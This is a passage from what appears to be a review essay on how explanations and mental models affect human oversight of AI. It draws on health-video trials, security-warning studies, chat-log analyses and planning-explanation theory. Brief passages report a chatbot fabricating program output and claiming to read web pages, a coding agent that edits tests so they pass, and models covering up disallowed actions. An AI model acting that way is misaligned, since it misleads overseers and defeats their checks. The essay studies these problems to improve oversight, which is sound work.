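Downs, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive video behavioral intervention to reduce adolescent females' STD risk*, randomly assigned 300 urban girls to an interactive video, a book with the same content, or commercially available brochures. Each group had further sessions after one, three and six months. The video group was more likely to report abstaining from sex in the first three months and reported fewer condom failures in the next three. At six months, they were also less likely to report having been diagnosed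 with a sexually transmitted disease. However, they had gained no more knowledge than the controls.

Accounts of the diagnoses differ. According to the scoping review, clinical testing showed that controls were twice as likely to have a disease. But in the trial's own abstract, the significant difference is in the girls' reports, and the laboratory test for chlamydia showed only a non-significant trend in the same direction. In their 2015 account, Downs and colleagues call the clinical tests underpowered, meaning there were too few to detect a realistic effect reliably. They add that confirmed chlamydia diagnoses fell by more than half among African American participants. But this came from a follow-up analysis, and searching through subgroups often turns up differences due to chance.

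#### What a content-matched control can isolate

The book was the only control in the 12 studies that gave the same information as the intervention, so any advantage of the video over the book must come from how the video presented that information, with acted scenes, choices and rehearsal. Downs, Ashcraft and colleagues (2018), in *Video Intervention to Increase Perceived Self-Efficacy for Condom Use*, report that the video group did better than the book group and suggest that the medium itself had an effect. The two groups gained equally in knowledge, as one would expect from two versions of the same information.

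But comparing the video with the book can't test the choice of what to tell people, because the girls who read the book also benefited from whatever the interviews had revealed. To test that choice, researchers would have to compare the book with another of the same length and quality whose authors had chosen the facts without interviewing anybody. Similarly, a trial of an AI explanation needs a content-matched control group to test whether the writing helps, and a second control group, given a well-made general explanation of the same length, to test whether the choice of facts helps.

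Vogt and Schaefer's trial comes closest to testing the choice of facts. In this double-blind trial, young women read a brochure about the pill that either was based on mental models research or followed standard recommendations for informing patients. Over three months of follow-up, the brochures did equally well on all three outcomes. This is only one trial, and standard advice about the pill may already have been good enough to leave little room for improvement. But the result suggests that a careful general explanation can be hard to beat.

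#### The second trial

In 2011 the developers remade their video as *Seventeen Days*, with a more diverse cast and more material about pregnancy. *Evaluation of Seventeen Days in Ohio, Pennsylvania, and West Virginia* (Eichner, Salaway and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger trial, run by a team at the University of Pittsburgh. The team randomly assigned 1,317 sexually active girls, recruited at 20 clinics, to *Seventeen Days* or to a video about safe driving made by Ford. The driving video taught nothing about sex, so a benefit from *Seventeen Days* should have been easier to show than in the 2004 comparison.

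After six months, 37% of the *Seventeen Days* group and 38% of the driving group had either abstained from sex or used a condom every time over the previous three months. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit looks unlikely. Infections and pregnancies did not differ significantly either. A US government evidence review, *Study Details*, rated the trial's quality as high and recorded no significant effect on behaviour.

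This trial had many problems. The researchers had wanted 1,628 participants, and only 51% of those they enrolled completed the six-month survey. The questionnaire asked for a calendar of sexual activity, which was so tedious that many girls left parts of it blank. Of the 674 girls who answered, 150 reported sex but no protection, and the analysts had to assume that they had not used condoms. A programming error also deleted data about protection from both groups.

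Girls may not have watched enough of the video, either. Waiting times at the clinics were shorter than expected, and only 61% of the *Seventeen Days* group finished the 35 minutes of core material. But among those who answered the six-month survey, 82% had finished it, so low exposure can't easily explain the whole result. No viewer opened the optional segment on birth control, a subject the new version had been expanded to cover.

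Downs and colleagues found in 2018 that, six months later, the video's viewers did feel more confident about obtaining condoms. They also scored slightly higher on knowledge of condoms, averaging 3.76 against 3.64 in the control group. At the start of the trial, though, condom use was associated with girls' confidence about negotiating with a partner, not with their confidence about obtaining condoms. The video may therefore have raised a kind of confidence that had little effect on whether these girls used condoms.

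The first trial would have looked like a failure if the researchers had measured only knowledge, and they might have called the second a success if they had measured only knowledge and confidence. Testing an explanation for overseers with only a comprehension quiz is likely to mislead in the same way.

### Computer security warnings

Computer security is the closest parallel to overseeing AI. A warning interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Most warnings are false alarms, and the user has to recognise the few that aren't.

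Researchers at Carnegie Mellon interviewed 10 advanced users, who had a background in computer security, and 20 novices, who did not. They showed each person several warnings and asked what a friend who had received them should do. The advanced users thought about what had just happened on the computer. Novices often judged a warning by its appearance, and eight of them gave that as a reason to trust it.

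Some of the novices' mistakes would have been hard to guess. Seven thought it was safer to open a suspicious attachment than to save it, because they believed that opening a file only displayed a preview, whereas saving it put the file on the computer permanently. The advanced users preferred saving, which lets antivirus software scan the file before it runs. Six novices thought a bank's website ought to be safe to use because banks have good security. Banks do, but a warning about the site's certificate can mean that the site doesn't belong to the bank. Telling these users that the connection might be insecure would probably not have helped, since they already believed the bank's security would protect them.

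The researchers then redesigned some warnings and tested them online with 733 people, comparing four existing warnings with two new versions of each in low-risk and high-risk situations. In some cases the new versions improved people's understanding and made them more motivated to take the safest action. But the researchers could not show that people responded differently to high and low risk. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) similarly describes the redesigned warnings as improving motivation and responses, but not people's ability to distinguish high risk from low.

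The new versions therefore seem to have shifted the criterion without improving discrimination. This is a poor result for people with work to do, because each needless precaution takes time and gives them another reason to ignore the next warning.

Motivation also seemed to predict safe action better than understanding did. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may both feel more motivated and act more safely. But someone could understand a warning and still click through it. Explaining the risk more clearly to the fictional code reviewers, for instance, would not have made sending a change back less of a nuisance.

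#### Getting people to look

A warning can also fail because users don't read it. According to *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), a doctoral thesis, overuse of dialogs has led to habituation, a strong tendency among users to ignore them. The thesis describes this as hard to study because people take more risks in a laboratory than in daily life and the effects are usually very small.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues got around the first difficulty by paying people to review online games without telling them that one of the gaming sites belonged to the researchers. That site displayed what looked like a request from Windows to install Microsoft software. Some participants saw the publisher's name as "Microsoft Corporation", while others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", which should have made them suspicious.

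The researchers added features to draw attention to the publisher's name. Some blocked the option to install until the user had waited for an animation, swiped the mouse across the name or typed it out. In a second experiment, a game asked for access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. The best features cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. The effects were similar in size in both experiments, although the second had fewer participants and less certain results.

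In a third experiment, the researchers tried to wear out participants' attention by repeatedly showing them the same dialog with nothing useful in the highlighted field. Then the field suddenly contained information they needed to choose correctly. Participants whose dialogs had the researchers' preferred blocking features were two to three times more likely to notice this information the first time it appeared than those who saw ordinary dialogs.

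These features made people look at the one field that differed between a safe request and a dangerous one, which should help them tell the two apart instead of making them warier of everything. The features did not teach anyone how malware works. A company using a coding agent could do something similar by locking the merge button until the reviewer has opened any test files that the agent changed. The reviewer would still need to know what a weakened test looks like, so this would work best alongside an explanation.

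Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find the typing requirement quite annoying, and thought it might suit only situations where a mistake would be especially serious. Habituation can also spread from one message to others that look like it. An overseer who has dismissed hundreds of routine notifications may therefore pay little attention to even an AI agent's first request for approval if it appears in the same kind of box.

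## What interviews, surveys and chat logs show people get wrong about AI

Security researchers found in interviews that some novices thought opening an attachment was safer than saving it. People who explain AI systems need findings this specific. But much of the research on beliefs about AI records what people believe without establishing what is true of the system.

### Interviews

*Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews that NIST researchers held with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. The two groups saw AI in much the same way and expressed their views only slightly differently, so the interviews did not produce the long list of public mistakes that the radon research might lead readers to expect. Both groups described AI by how it resembles or differs from humans, and both raised ethical questions about the people who make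 and use it.

The questions probably explain much of this. Interviewers asked what people thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence", what it does well, whether they trusted it, and which single word they would use to describe it. Nobody had to predict what a particular system would do, so few answers could be wrong. The groups also overlapped in how they rated their own knowledge of AI. In the appendix by Jensen and colleagues, 11 of the 25 members of the public rated theirs as moderate, as did 5 of the 20 experts.

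Ho and Goh (2025), in *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*, used seven focus groups to compare how drivers, non-drivers and technology developers in Singapore think about self-driving cars. All three groups expected benefits from driverless transport services, but they differed over the risks, notably those involving the technology and the effects on society. A mistaken belief about what the car can detect would matter to a driver who has to take over, while a disagreement about how driverless taxis would affect society may come down to values. Participants may have kept unusual beliefs to themselves in the focus groups.

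Questions about a single feature produce more usable answers. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 18 Chinese chatbot users, aged 19 to 27, how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. The feature stores details from a user's conversations and adds relevant ones to later conversations. Some thought the chatbot remembered things only within one conversation, and people who believe this may open a new chat to clear an instruction that has gone wrong. Others thought their chats went into the training data and might reach other users that way. A third group, often with some technical background, thought the system summarised what it read, and one of them correctly guessed that it kept the extracts in a separate store. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

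The first of these beliefs could mislead an overseer. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to check a contract, doubts the answer and opens a new chat for a second opinion. If the product has carried notes over from the first chat, the second opinion isn't independent.

The belief about training data is harder to judge right or wrong. Ordinary use doesn't change the model, but a company may save chats and train later models on them, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Whether a given chat is used for training depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings.

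Interviews can also create the beliefs they record. One of Zhang's participants wondered whether memory came from training on massive data, and another wasn't sure ChatGPT had a memory. People who have never thought about where their chats go will still offer a theory when an interviewer asks, though they may never have acted on it. There is better evidence that people believe memory ends with the conversation, because that belief fits something they do.

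Experience also affects how people interpret failures. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react to nonsensical output. Users with a computer science background or a lot of practice saw it as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as the model acting on its own, which they found uncanny. An overseer who interprets such output as an error will probably retry, while one who interprets it as independent action may stop the system. With a coding agent that sometimes deletes other teams' files, the novices' reaction could occasionally be safer.

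### Programming chats

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) inferred people's beliefs from what they typed. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot's configuration is public, so the researchers knew it couldn't open web pages, run code, produce images or recall earlier conversations. They looked for prompts in which users assumed it could.

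Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, and people reviewed the ones the models flagged as suspicious. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of them contained at least one of eight potential misconceptions.

| Potential misconception | What one user asked for | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access: it can read web pages | Look at a website showing how to use a forecasting tool | 221 |
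| Algebra: it works like a calculator | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 |
| Code execution: it can run programs | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| Non-text output: it can make images or sound | "make an image of a horse with 3 heads" | 62 |
| Session memory: it recalls earlier conversations | A reminder of an instruction the user had given earlier | 8 |
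| Local machine access: it can act on the user's computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| Continuous training: it knows the latest software | Code rewritten for the newest OpenAI interface | 6 |
| Clear session: it obeys a command to start afresh | "clear", with nothing else in the message | 5 |

The 450 conversations in which programmers misunderstood their tools make up about 4% of all 11,429. The true share is probably higher, since the screening will have missed some. The 450 are also 60% of the 754 conversations that language models had selected as likely cases, but because of that selection, the 60% doesn't apply to programmers in general.

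Users' wording also doesn't reliably show what they believe. Some users may have been testing the chatbot, and 18% of the 450 conversations looked as if they might contain pasted coursework. A student who pastes in an exercise that says "draw the graph" may have no opinion about whether the chatbot can draw.

The researchers kept only misconceptions that leave a clear trace in the chat logs. In an earlier round, they tried to identify users who expected the chatbot to find out whether a program "works", which usually requires running it, but they gave up because they couldn't agree on what users meant by the question. This belief may be the most important one for code reviewers, since a reviewer who thinks the assistant has already run the program has less reason to test it. Chat logs can't show how common the belief is.

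#### Errors that the system hides

The chatbot often failed to correct its users. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit refusal, such as a statement that it could not browse the internet, in only 31% of the 450 conversations. Refusals appeared in 63% of conversations where users wanted images or sound, but only 25% of those where users expected it to read web pages. A text-only chatbot can falsely claim to have read something more easily than it can fake a picture. One user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and displayed its supposed output, which included two numbers that weren't on the list.

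Some mistakes lasted longer than others. Treating the chatbot as able to read web pages recurred in another conversation at 18% of the IP addresses where it had occurred. Asking for images or sound didn't recur at any of its 62 addresses. Those users may have learned from a visible failure what the chatbot couldn't do, or they may have left for a product that made pictures, and the logs can't show which.

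If the first account is right, explanations should focus on what overseers won't discover by using the system. They will soon notice that a tool can't draw, but they may never find out that it invented its test results.

Many assistants now browse the web and run code, so several of the beliefs in the table have become true of them. The opposite mistake, thinking an assistant can't do something it can, can then do more harm. In the workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent can't read the files named in a project's .gitignore list. These are files that version-control software should leave out, and they often contain passwords. If the agent can read them, the programmer may unknowingly send secrets to another company. The expert model therefore also has to reflect changes in a product's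 permissions.

### How accurate people think AI is

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of about 1,500 people thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, with little difference between users and non-users.

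These answers don't show whether people are well calibrated, because nobody can compare "sometimes" with an error rate. They may also partly reflect how people feel about AI. In the second survey, the odds of saying that mistakes happen often were 4.55 times as high among people who were very concerned about generative AI as among the rest.

In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from difficult multiple-choice exams or from trivia quizzes, and most participants lacked the expertise to check the exam answers themselves.

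The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained information about their own errors that their explanations didn't convey.

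Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly, but this may be partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half of the chosen questions right. Even someone who knew how well chatbots usually perform would have guessed too high by relying on that knowledge. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

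In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. Matching that statement to the model's internal probability improved both calibration and discrimination in a reanalysis of the data, but people's own answers to the exam questions got no better.

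These findings come from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old models, so the figures should not be used to describe current ones. But it is still not safe to rely on a newer model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were still overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks, where overseers most need warning that an answer may be wrong, and underconfident on the easiest tasks.

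#### Knowing how often, but not why

Feedback can teach people how often an assistant is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people took advice from a helpful, an unhelpful or a mixed AI assistant and learned how it had done. When they disagreed with the unhelpful assistant, it changed their minds 56% of the time in the first round but only 35% in the fourth. They rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.0 for the helpful one. They were worse at working out why it was wrong. In the last round, their accuracy was 51% before they talked to the assistant and 47% afterwards.

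An overseer who knows the rate but not the causes is in the same position as the clinician who was 90% confident in every scan.

Schrills and Franke (2020) point out in *How to Answer Why* that when someone wrongly predicts an AI's output, the error doesn't reveal which belief caused it. The person's mental model may lack a relevant factor, include an irrelevant one, or connect the factors wrongly. Their example is a tool for diagnosing diabetes that takes the time of day into account, because meals change blood sugar. One user may mispredict its output because they don't know it considers the time of day, and another because they assume it judges blood sugar differently in people who already have diabetes. They could score equally badly on a prediction test and still need different explanations.

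Schrills and Franke proposed a test in which people watch a mock AI whose rules the researchers wrote, and then pick out those rules from a list. The test would show what people had misunderstood, but it only works for a system whose rules someone knows. Schrills and Franke reported no results.

First impressions may matter as much as experience. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work on three tasks with one of six language models, after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted how their impressions of it changed, but how well the tasks went didn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who say a product met their expectations are almost certain to say they like it. Still,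 it suggests that an overseer who first learns about a tool from the vendor's sales page may keep that impression for some time.

### When the public and the experts disagree

A question about whether a chatbot can open a web page has a right answer. Large surveys comparing experts with the public mostly ask questions that don't. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, usefulness, and whether the development would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the averages were:

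| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The question was about risk "for yourself personally", and a professor of computer science and a call-centre worker may face different risks from the same development. Both may be judging correctly, so the answers don't show that the public has the risks wrong.

The groups also weighed risk differently. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation to each group that predicts a person's overall judgement from their ratings of risk and benefit. On a scale from −1 to +1, with rounded coefficients, the results were:

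experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

If perceived risk rises by 10 points out of 100 and benefit stays the same, the predicted overall judgement falls by about 2 points for an expert and 3.6 for a member of the public. Neither group is making a factual error, because how much a possible harm should count against a possible gain is a question of value. An explanation that tried to make the public weigh risk and benefit as experts do would be persuasion.

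The public was gloomier on average because its ratings of risk and benefit differed from the experts', not because it weighted them differently. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives −20, the same as the public's actual score, because the experts' lower starting point cancels out their lighter weighting of risk. The ratings mix beliefs about facts with personal circumstances and values, which a survey like this can't separate.

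An interviewer could distinguish a mistaken belief about AI from an objection to its use by asking for reasons. Suppose someone rates medical AI as very risky because they think no doctor looks at its results. If doctors do look, a sentence can correct that belief. If the person still objects to a machine having any part in a diagnosis, that objection is not a factual mistake that an explanation could correct.

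The public in this study was more inclined than the experts to expect that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity. One side's forecasts will turn out to be more nearly right, but the experts' forecasts can't be treated as the correct answers. The 119 experts were volunteers from about 450 invited researchers, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

In the US, too, experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. According to Communications of the ACM, 56% of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet in Pew's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, both groups wanted more control over how AI affects them and worried that regulation would fall short. Pew also found that male and female experts sometimes disagree.

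The same distinction between discrimination and criterion applies to oversight. Two radiologists may agree about which bleeds the CT tool misses but differ in how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more. A hospital may have good reason to set a common threshold, but it should do so openly, as a policy. An explanation that presents the threshold as a fact about the tool would hide that the hospital chose it.

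### Which misconceptions would change an overseer's decision

Lin's article groups common errors about language models into six types, each of which contains some truth. The argument is conceptual, and the article has no data of its own on how many people hold each belief. Lin focuses mainly on how people evaluate, design and regulate these systems, so the table's last column applies the test from risk communication to overseers.

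| Misconception | What is true in it | Would correcting it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Their basic training is predicting the next piece of text | Often. Someone who thinks an agent only writes text may give it access to files or payments too readily |
| They produce the average of the internet | They learn patterns from an enormous body of text | Rarely |
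| They just repeat memorised training data | They do sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Sometimes. Someone who thinks every answer comes from a real document may not check that a cited source exists |
| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Use doesn't alter the model, but the product may store notes | Yes. It affects what people type in and whether a new chat is a fresh check |
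| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Only for people who choose or modify models |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without having a human-like mind | Sometimes. Someone who expects human-like ability may not check easy tasks |

Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. An overseer who knew only how the underlying model had been trained would have badly underestimated the system.

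The second misconception is mostly harmless, but the confusion behind it can matter: people overlook that a language model can produce many different outputs for the same request, and that each run gives only one of them. An overseer who tries a prompt once, likes the result and approves the prompt for a thousand customers has tested only one of the outputs those customers could get.

The last misconception also affects what people conclude from errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people lowered their estimate of a system's accuracy more after a mistake on an easy task than after one on a hard task. Lin argues that language models have no consciousness or human-like understanding, but an overseer can learn which tasks a system gets wrong without settling that question.

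Some corrections aren't worth making. Lin criticises the American Psychological Association's warning that whoever runs a generative AI tool will likely have access to what authors enter, because products differ in what they store and who can see it. That is true, but an author who believes the warning will keep confidential data out of the tool, and at worst will miss the chance to use a safe one.

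The taxonomy also omits the kind of mistake that matters most in the examples from earlier sections. The clinician who trusts a low score on a thin bleed and the reviewer who takes a green mark as proof may hold none of the six misconceptions. Each error concerns a specific tool and way of working, so a course on how language models work could correct all six misconceptions without correcting either error.

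These studies also provide little evidence about appointed overseers, because the participants were mostly members of the public, online volunteers, students and anonymous chatbot users. A radiologist who has used one tool for two years may know its weaknesses far better than they would, but may also have stopped looking for errors after a long run of correct results. Even studies that record what reviewers of AI agents do in practice don't necessarily show which beliefs led them to do it.

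Sanchez and colleagues warn that results from interviews, drawings and prediction tests are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. Researchers could partly address this by using several methods on the same people. For example, they could ask a reviewer to predict what an agent will do with a task and explain the prediction, then check the software's logs to see which files the reviewer opens.

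O'Brien and colleagues would like to see a study of tools that organisations provide to their own staff, who may misunderstand which internal information those tools can access. They expect having a language model read every conversation might cost too much. A company that wants to explain one tool to 200 reviewers can start more cheaply with a dozen interviews.

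## Theories of choosing an explanation from what the overseer believes

Interviews can show what overseers believe, but someone still has to decide which facts to tell them. In risk communication, people decide by judgement. AI researchers have tried to define the right choice precisely enough for a computer to make it. Bayesian Teaching and learned onboarding rules, two methods tested in experiments, start from a model of the person. So do the theories below, which are more general but share assumptions that may not hold for modern AI.

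### Model reconciliation

Planning programs work out sequences of actions that reach a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticize the usual explanations of these plans as soliloquies, because the program justifies the plan by its own model of the world, which the listener may not share. That may suit an engineer who is debugging the program. Anyone else who finds a plan puzzling probably does so because their model differs from the program's, so the explanation should change their model until the plan makes sense. Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation.

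One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this. Telling them one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain the step.

The theory needs only a little notation. Mᴿ is the robot's model and Mᴴ is the overseer's idea of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot chooses a plan that is cheapest in its own model:

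C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ)

The plan puzzles the overseer if C(π, Mᴴ) is greater than C*(Mᴴ), meaning that the overseer can think of a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ, all of them true according to Mᴿ, that produces an updated model M′ in which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

The ideal explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine to a ward and there are three ways to get there.

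| Route | Robot's model | Overseer's model |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | Closed | Open, 4 minutes |
| South corridor | Open, 7 minutes | Open, 7 minutes |
| Walkway | Locked, would take 5 minutes | Open, 10 minutes |

The overseer also thinks the robot can carry two trays, when it can carry three. The robot takes the south corridor, which takes 7 minutes, the best time available in its own model. The best time in the overseer's model is 4 minutes, so the robot seems to be wasting 3 minutes and the overseer may redirect it. Telling the overseer that the north corridor is closed is enough to prevent this. The overseer then compares 7 minutes with 10 and agrees with the robot. The overseer is still wrong about the trays and the walkway, but these mistakes don't affect which route looks best.

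Chakraborti and colleagues have the program search for an explanation. It starts with the overseer's model, tries out corrections, and stops at the smallest set that makes the plan the best one under the corrected model. Simpler methods do worse. Listing every difference between the models would give the overseer four facts, three of them unnecessary. Listing only the differences about the chosen route would give the overseer none, because the overseer is already right about the south corridor.

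However, the smallest explanation may stop working once the overseer learns more. Suppose a colleague later mentions that the walkway takes only 5 minutes. The overseer, who still thinks it's open, now has a new reason to redirect the robot. Until then, the overseer's two mistakes about the walkway had cancelled each other out. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true fact can undo it. Adding one sentence to say that the walkway is locked would make this explanation monotonic. The longer version is probably better for someone who will oversee the robot for months and keep learning about the building.

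#### Agreement is not the same as good oversight

The risk communication rule also ignores mistakes that don't affect a decision. But it selects corrections that lead to a better decision, whereas model reconciliation selects corrections that make the overseer see the robot's plan as the best one. These criteria are equivalent only if the robot's model is right. If the north corridor reopened an hour ago but the robot's map still shows it closed, the model reconciliation explanation will persuade the overseer to accept a bad plan.

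The overseer at least learns which claim the plan depends on, and can phone someone near the corridor to check it. But the most useful fact might be that the robot's map updates only at midnight, because that would help the overseer catch this error and others like it. The search wouldn't favor that fact, since it doesn't make the plan look better.

The program also needs an accurate model of what the overseer believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, relax this assumption. If k of the overseer's beliefs are uncertain, there are 2ᵏ models the overseer might have, or 1,024 for ten uncertain beliefs. The program can look for one explanation that works for all of them, though it may include things the overseer already knows. Or it can ask the overseer questions first and then give a shorter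 explanation.

This approach also assumes that people can work out the best plan from the facts as well as the program can. That is reasonable when choosing among three routes but not when scheduling forty deliveries. A later paper with the same title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), says it is a challenge to use a model of someone's beliefs while also accounting for their cognitive abilities and preferences. Several explanations may also tie for the smallest. If the north corridor has both a locked door and a flooded floor, mentioning either one is enough to justify the detour. But an overseer who hears only about the door may send someone to unlock it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value such formally equivalent explanations differently.

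In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person does more of the work, testing a plan by adding constraints to the problem. Our overseer could ask for a plan that uses the walkway and see what the program returns. The program then doesn't have to infer which alternative the overseer had in mind.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe a study in which people judged a simulated robot's routes and could ask for facts missing from their own floor map. Most people correctly judged whether the routes were valid and optimal. This is encouraging, but the explanations supplied the facts needed to answer, so the result doesn't show whether people would notice errors in the robot's own map. In another study, participants explained routes to someone else. When they had to keep the information to a minimum, most gave the smallest complete explanation, so the theory seems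 to match how people explain simple routes.

### How a true explanation can leave a false belief

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people understand an AI system's behaviour through the everyday concepts they use for human behaviour, and that they may fill in what an explanation leaves out. Model reconciliation, by contrast, treats an explanation as facts that the listener adds to their model.

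Jacovi and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw it off the road. They divide this kind of story into four parts.

| Part of the story | In the crash |
|---|---|
| Internal representation: how the system represented the situation | The speed limit was 50 km/h |
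| Representation causes: what produced that representation | The sign, the camera and the debris |
| External causes: what affected the outcome in some other way | The bump |
| Contrast case: what would have happened otherwise | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly |

Most methods of explaining AI supply only some of these parts. Suppose a program classifies the cat in a photo as a carnivore, and an explanation tool correctly reports that the program detected whiskers. Because the cat has whiskers, the user assumes that the program detected those. But the program may have mistaken long blades of grass in the background for whiskers. In that case, the user's guess is reasonable but false, because the explanation gave the internal representation without its cause. The user would then be surprised if the program also detected whiskers in a photo of an animal that has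 none.

Highlighting part of an image shows which region affected the system's output but not how, so a clinician can mistake a highlighted area on a CT scan for evidence of a bleed.

Jacovi and colleagues analysed the methods but did not test them on users, so their work shows how people could go wrong but not how often they do. They mainly recommend supplying all four parts and letting people question the system. A fuller explanation of the cat photo would be that the program mistook the grass for whiskers and would have answered differently without the grass.

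One definition counts an explanation as successful if it gives someone a coherent mental model, one that further observations don't contradict. It doesn't require the model to be correct, because it's often impossible to establish what is correct. Its main weakness for oversight is that it doesn't specify how hard someone must look for contradictions. A code reviewer who thinks passing tests prove the work is done, and who never opens the test files, may go for months without seeing anything that contradicts this belief, so their mental model would count as coherent. A useful test of coherence would have to show overseers cases chosen to expose the mistakes that matter.

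### Agentic interpretability

Letting people ask questions is much easier when the AI system can hold a conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having language models teach people about themselves. Over several turns, the model would work out what the user knows and misunderstands, and explain what the user needs without waiting to be asked. The user would in turn form a better mental model of the AI.

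For instance, a reviewer might tell a coding agent that the tests are green and the change is ready to merge. The agent could reply that it had edited one of those tests and point to the line. It could leave this out if the reviewer had just asked about the edit. Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no picture of its user would have to guess what to explain, so it would succeed only by luck or by saying too much. A conversation could also uncover a belief that only one reviewer in fifty holds, which a dozen interviews would probably miss.

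Kim and colleagues support their proposal with hypothetical examples rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that it depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model might hide important behaviour, so they suggest that methods that inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better.

They also thought that most advanced models in 2025 did not consistently show severe, overt deception, which gave researchers time to develop the approach. That time may be running out, because Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have since tried to cover up disallowed actions. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model will cooperate, though this doesn't mean that models routinely lie when they explain themselves.

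Even a cooperative model may not know the answer. Kim and colleagues compare language models to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to state the grammar rules they follow. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that self-explanation can introduce new errors, especially when a model describes its own limitations. Overseers most need to hear about those limitations.

The model's picture of its user could also be wrong. *AI and World Models* (2026) expects such pictures to be unreliable, partly because the model will often have little evidence about the particular user. It also argues that whenever chatbots write phrases such as "I feel" or "I understand", they encourage users to falsely credit them with human-like mental states.

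Conversations are also hard to test. The user's replies become part of the explanation, so two people may learn different things. The payment company could have an engineer check every sentence of its written explanation and test it on a few reviewers, but it can't do that for 200 conversations that haven't happened yet. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary and using language models as stand-ins for users in cheap early tests.

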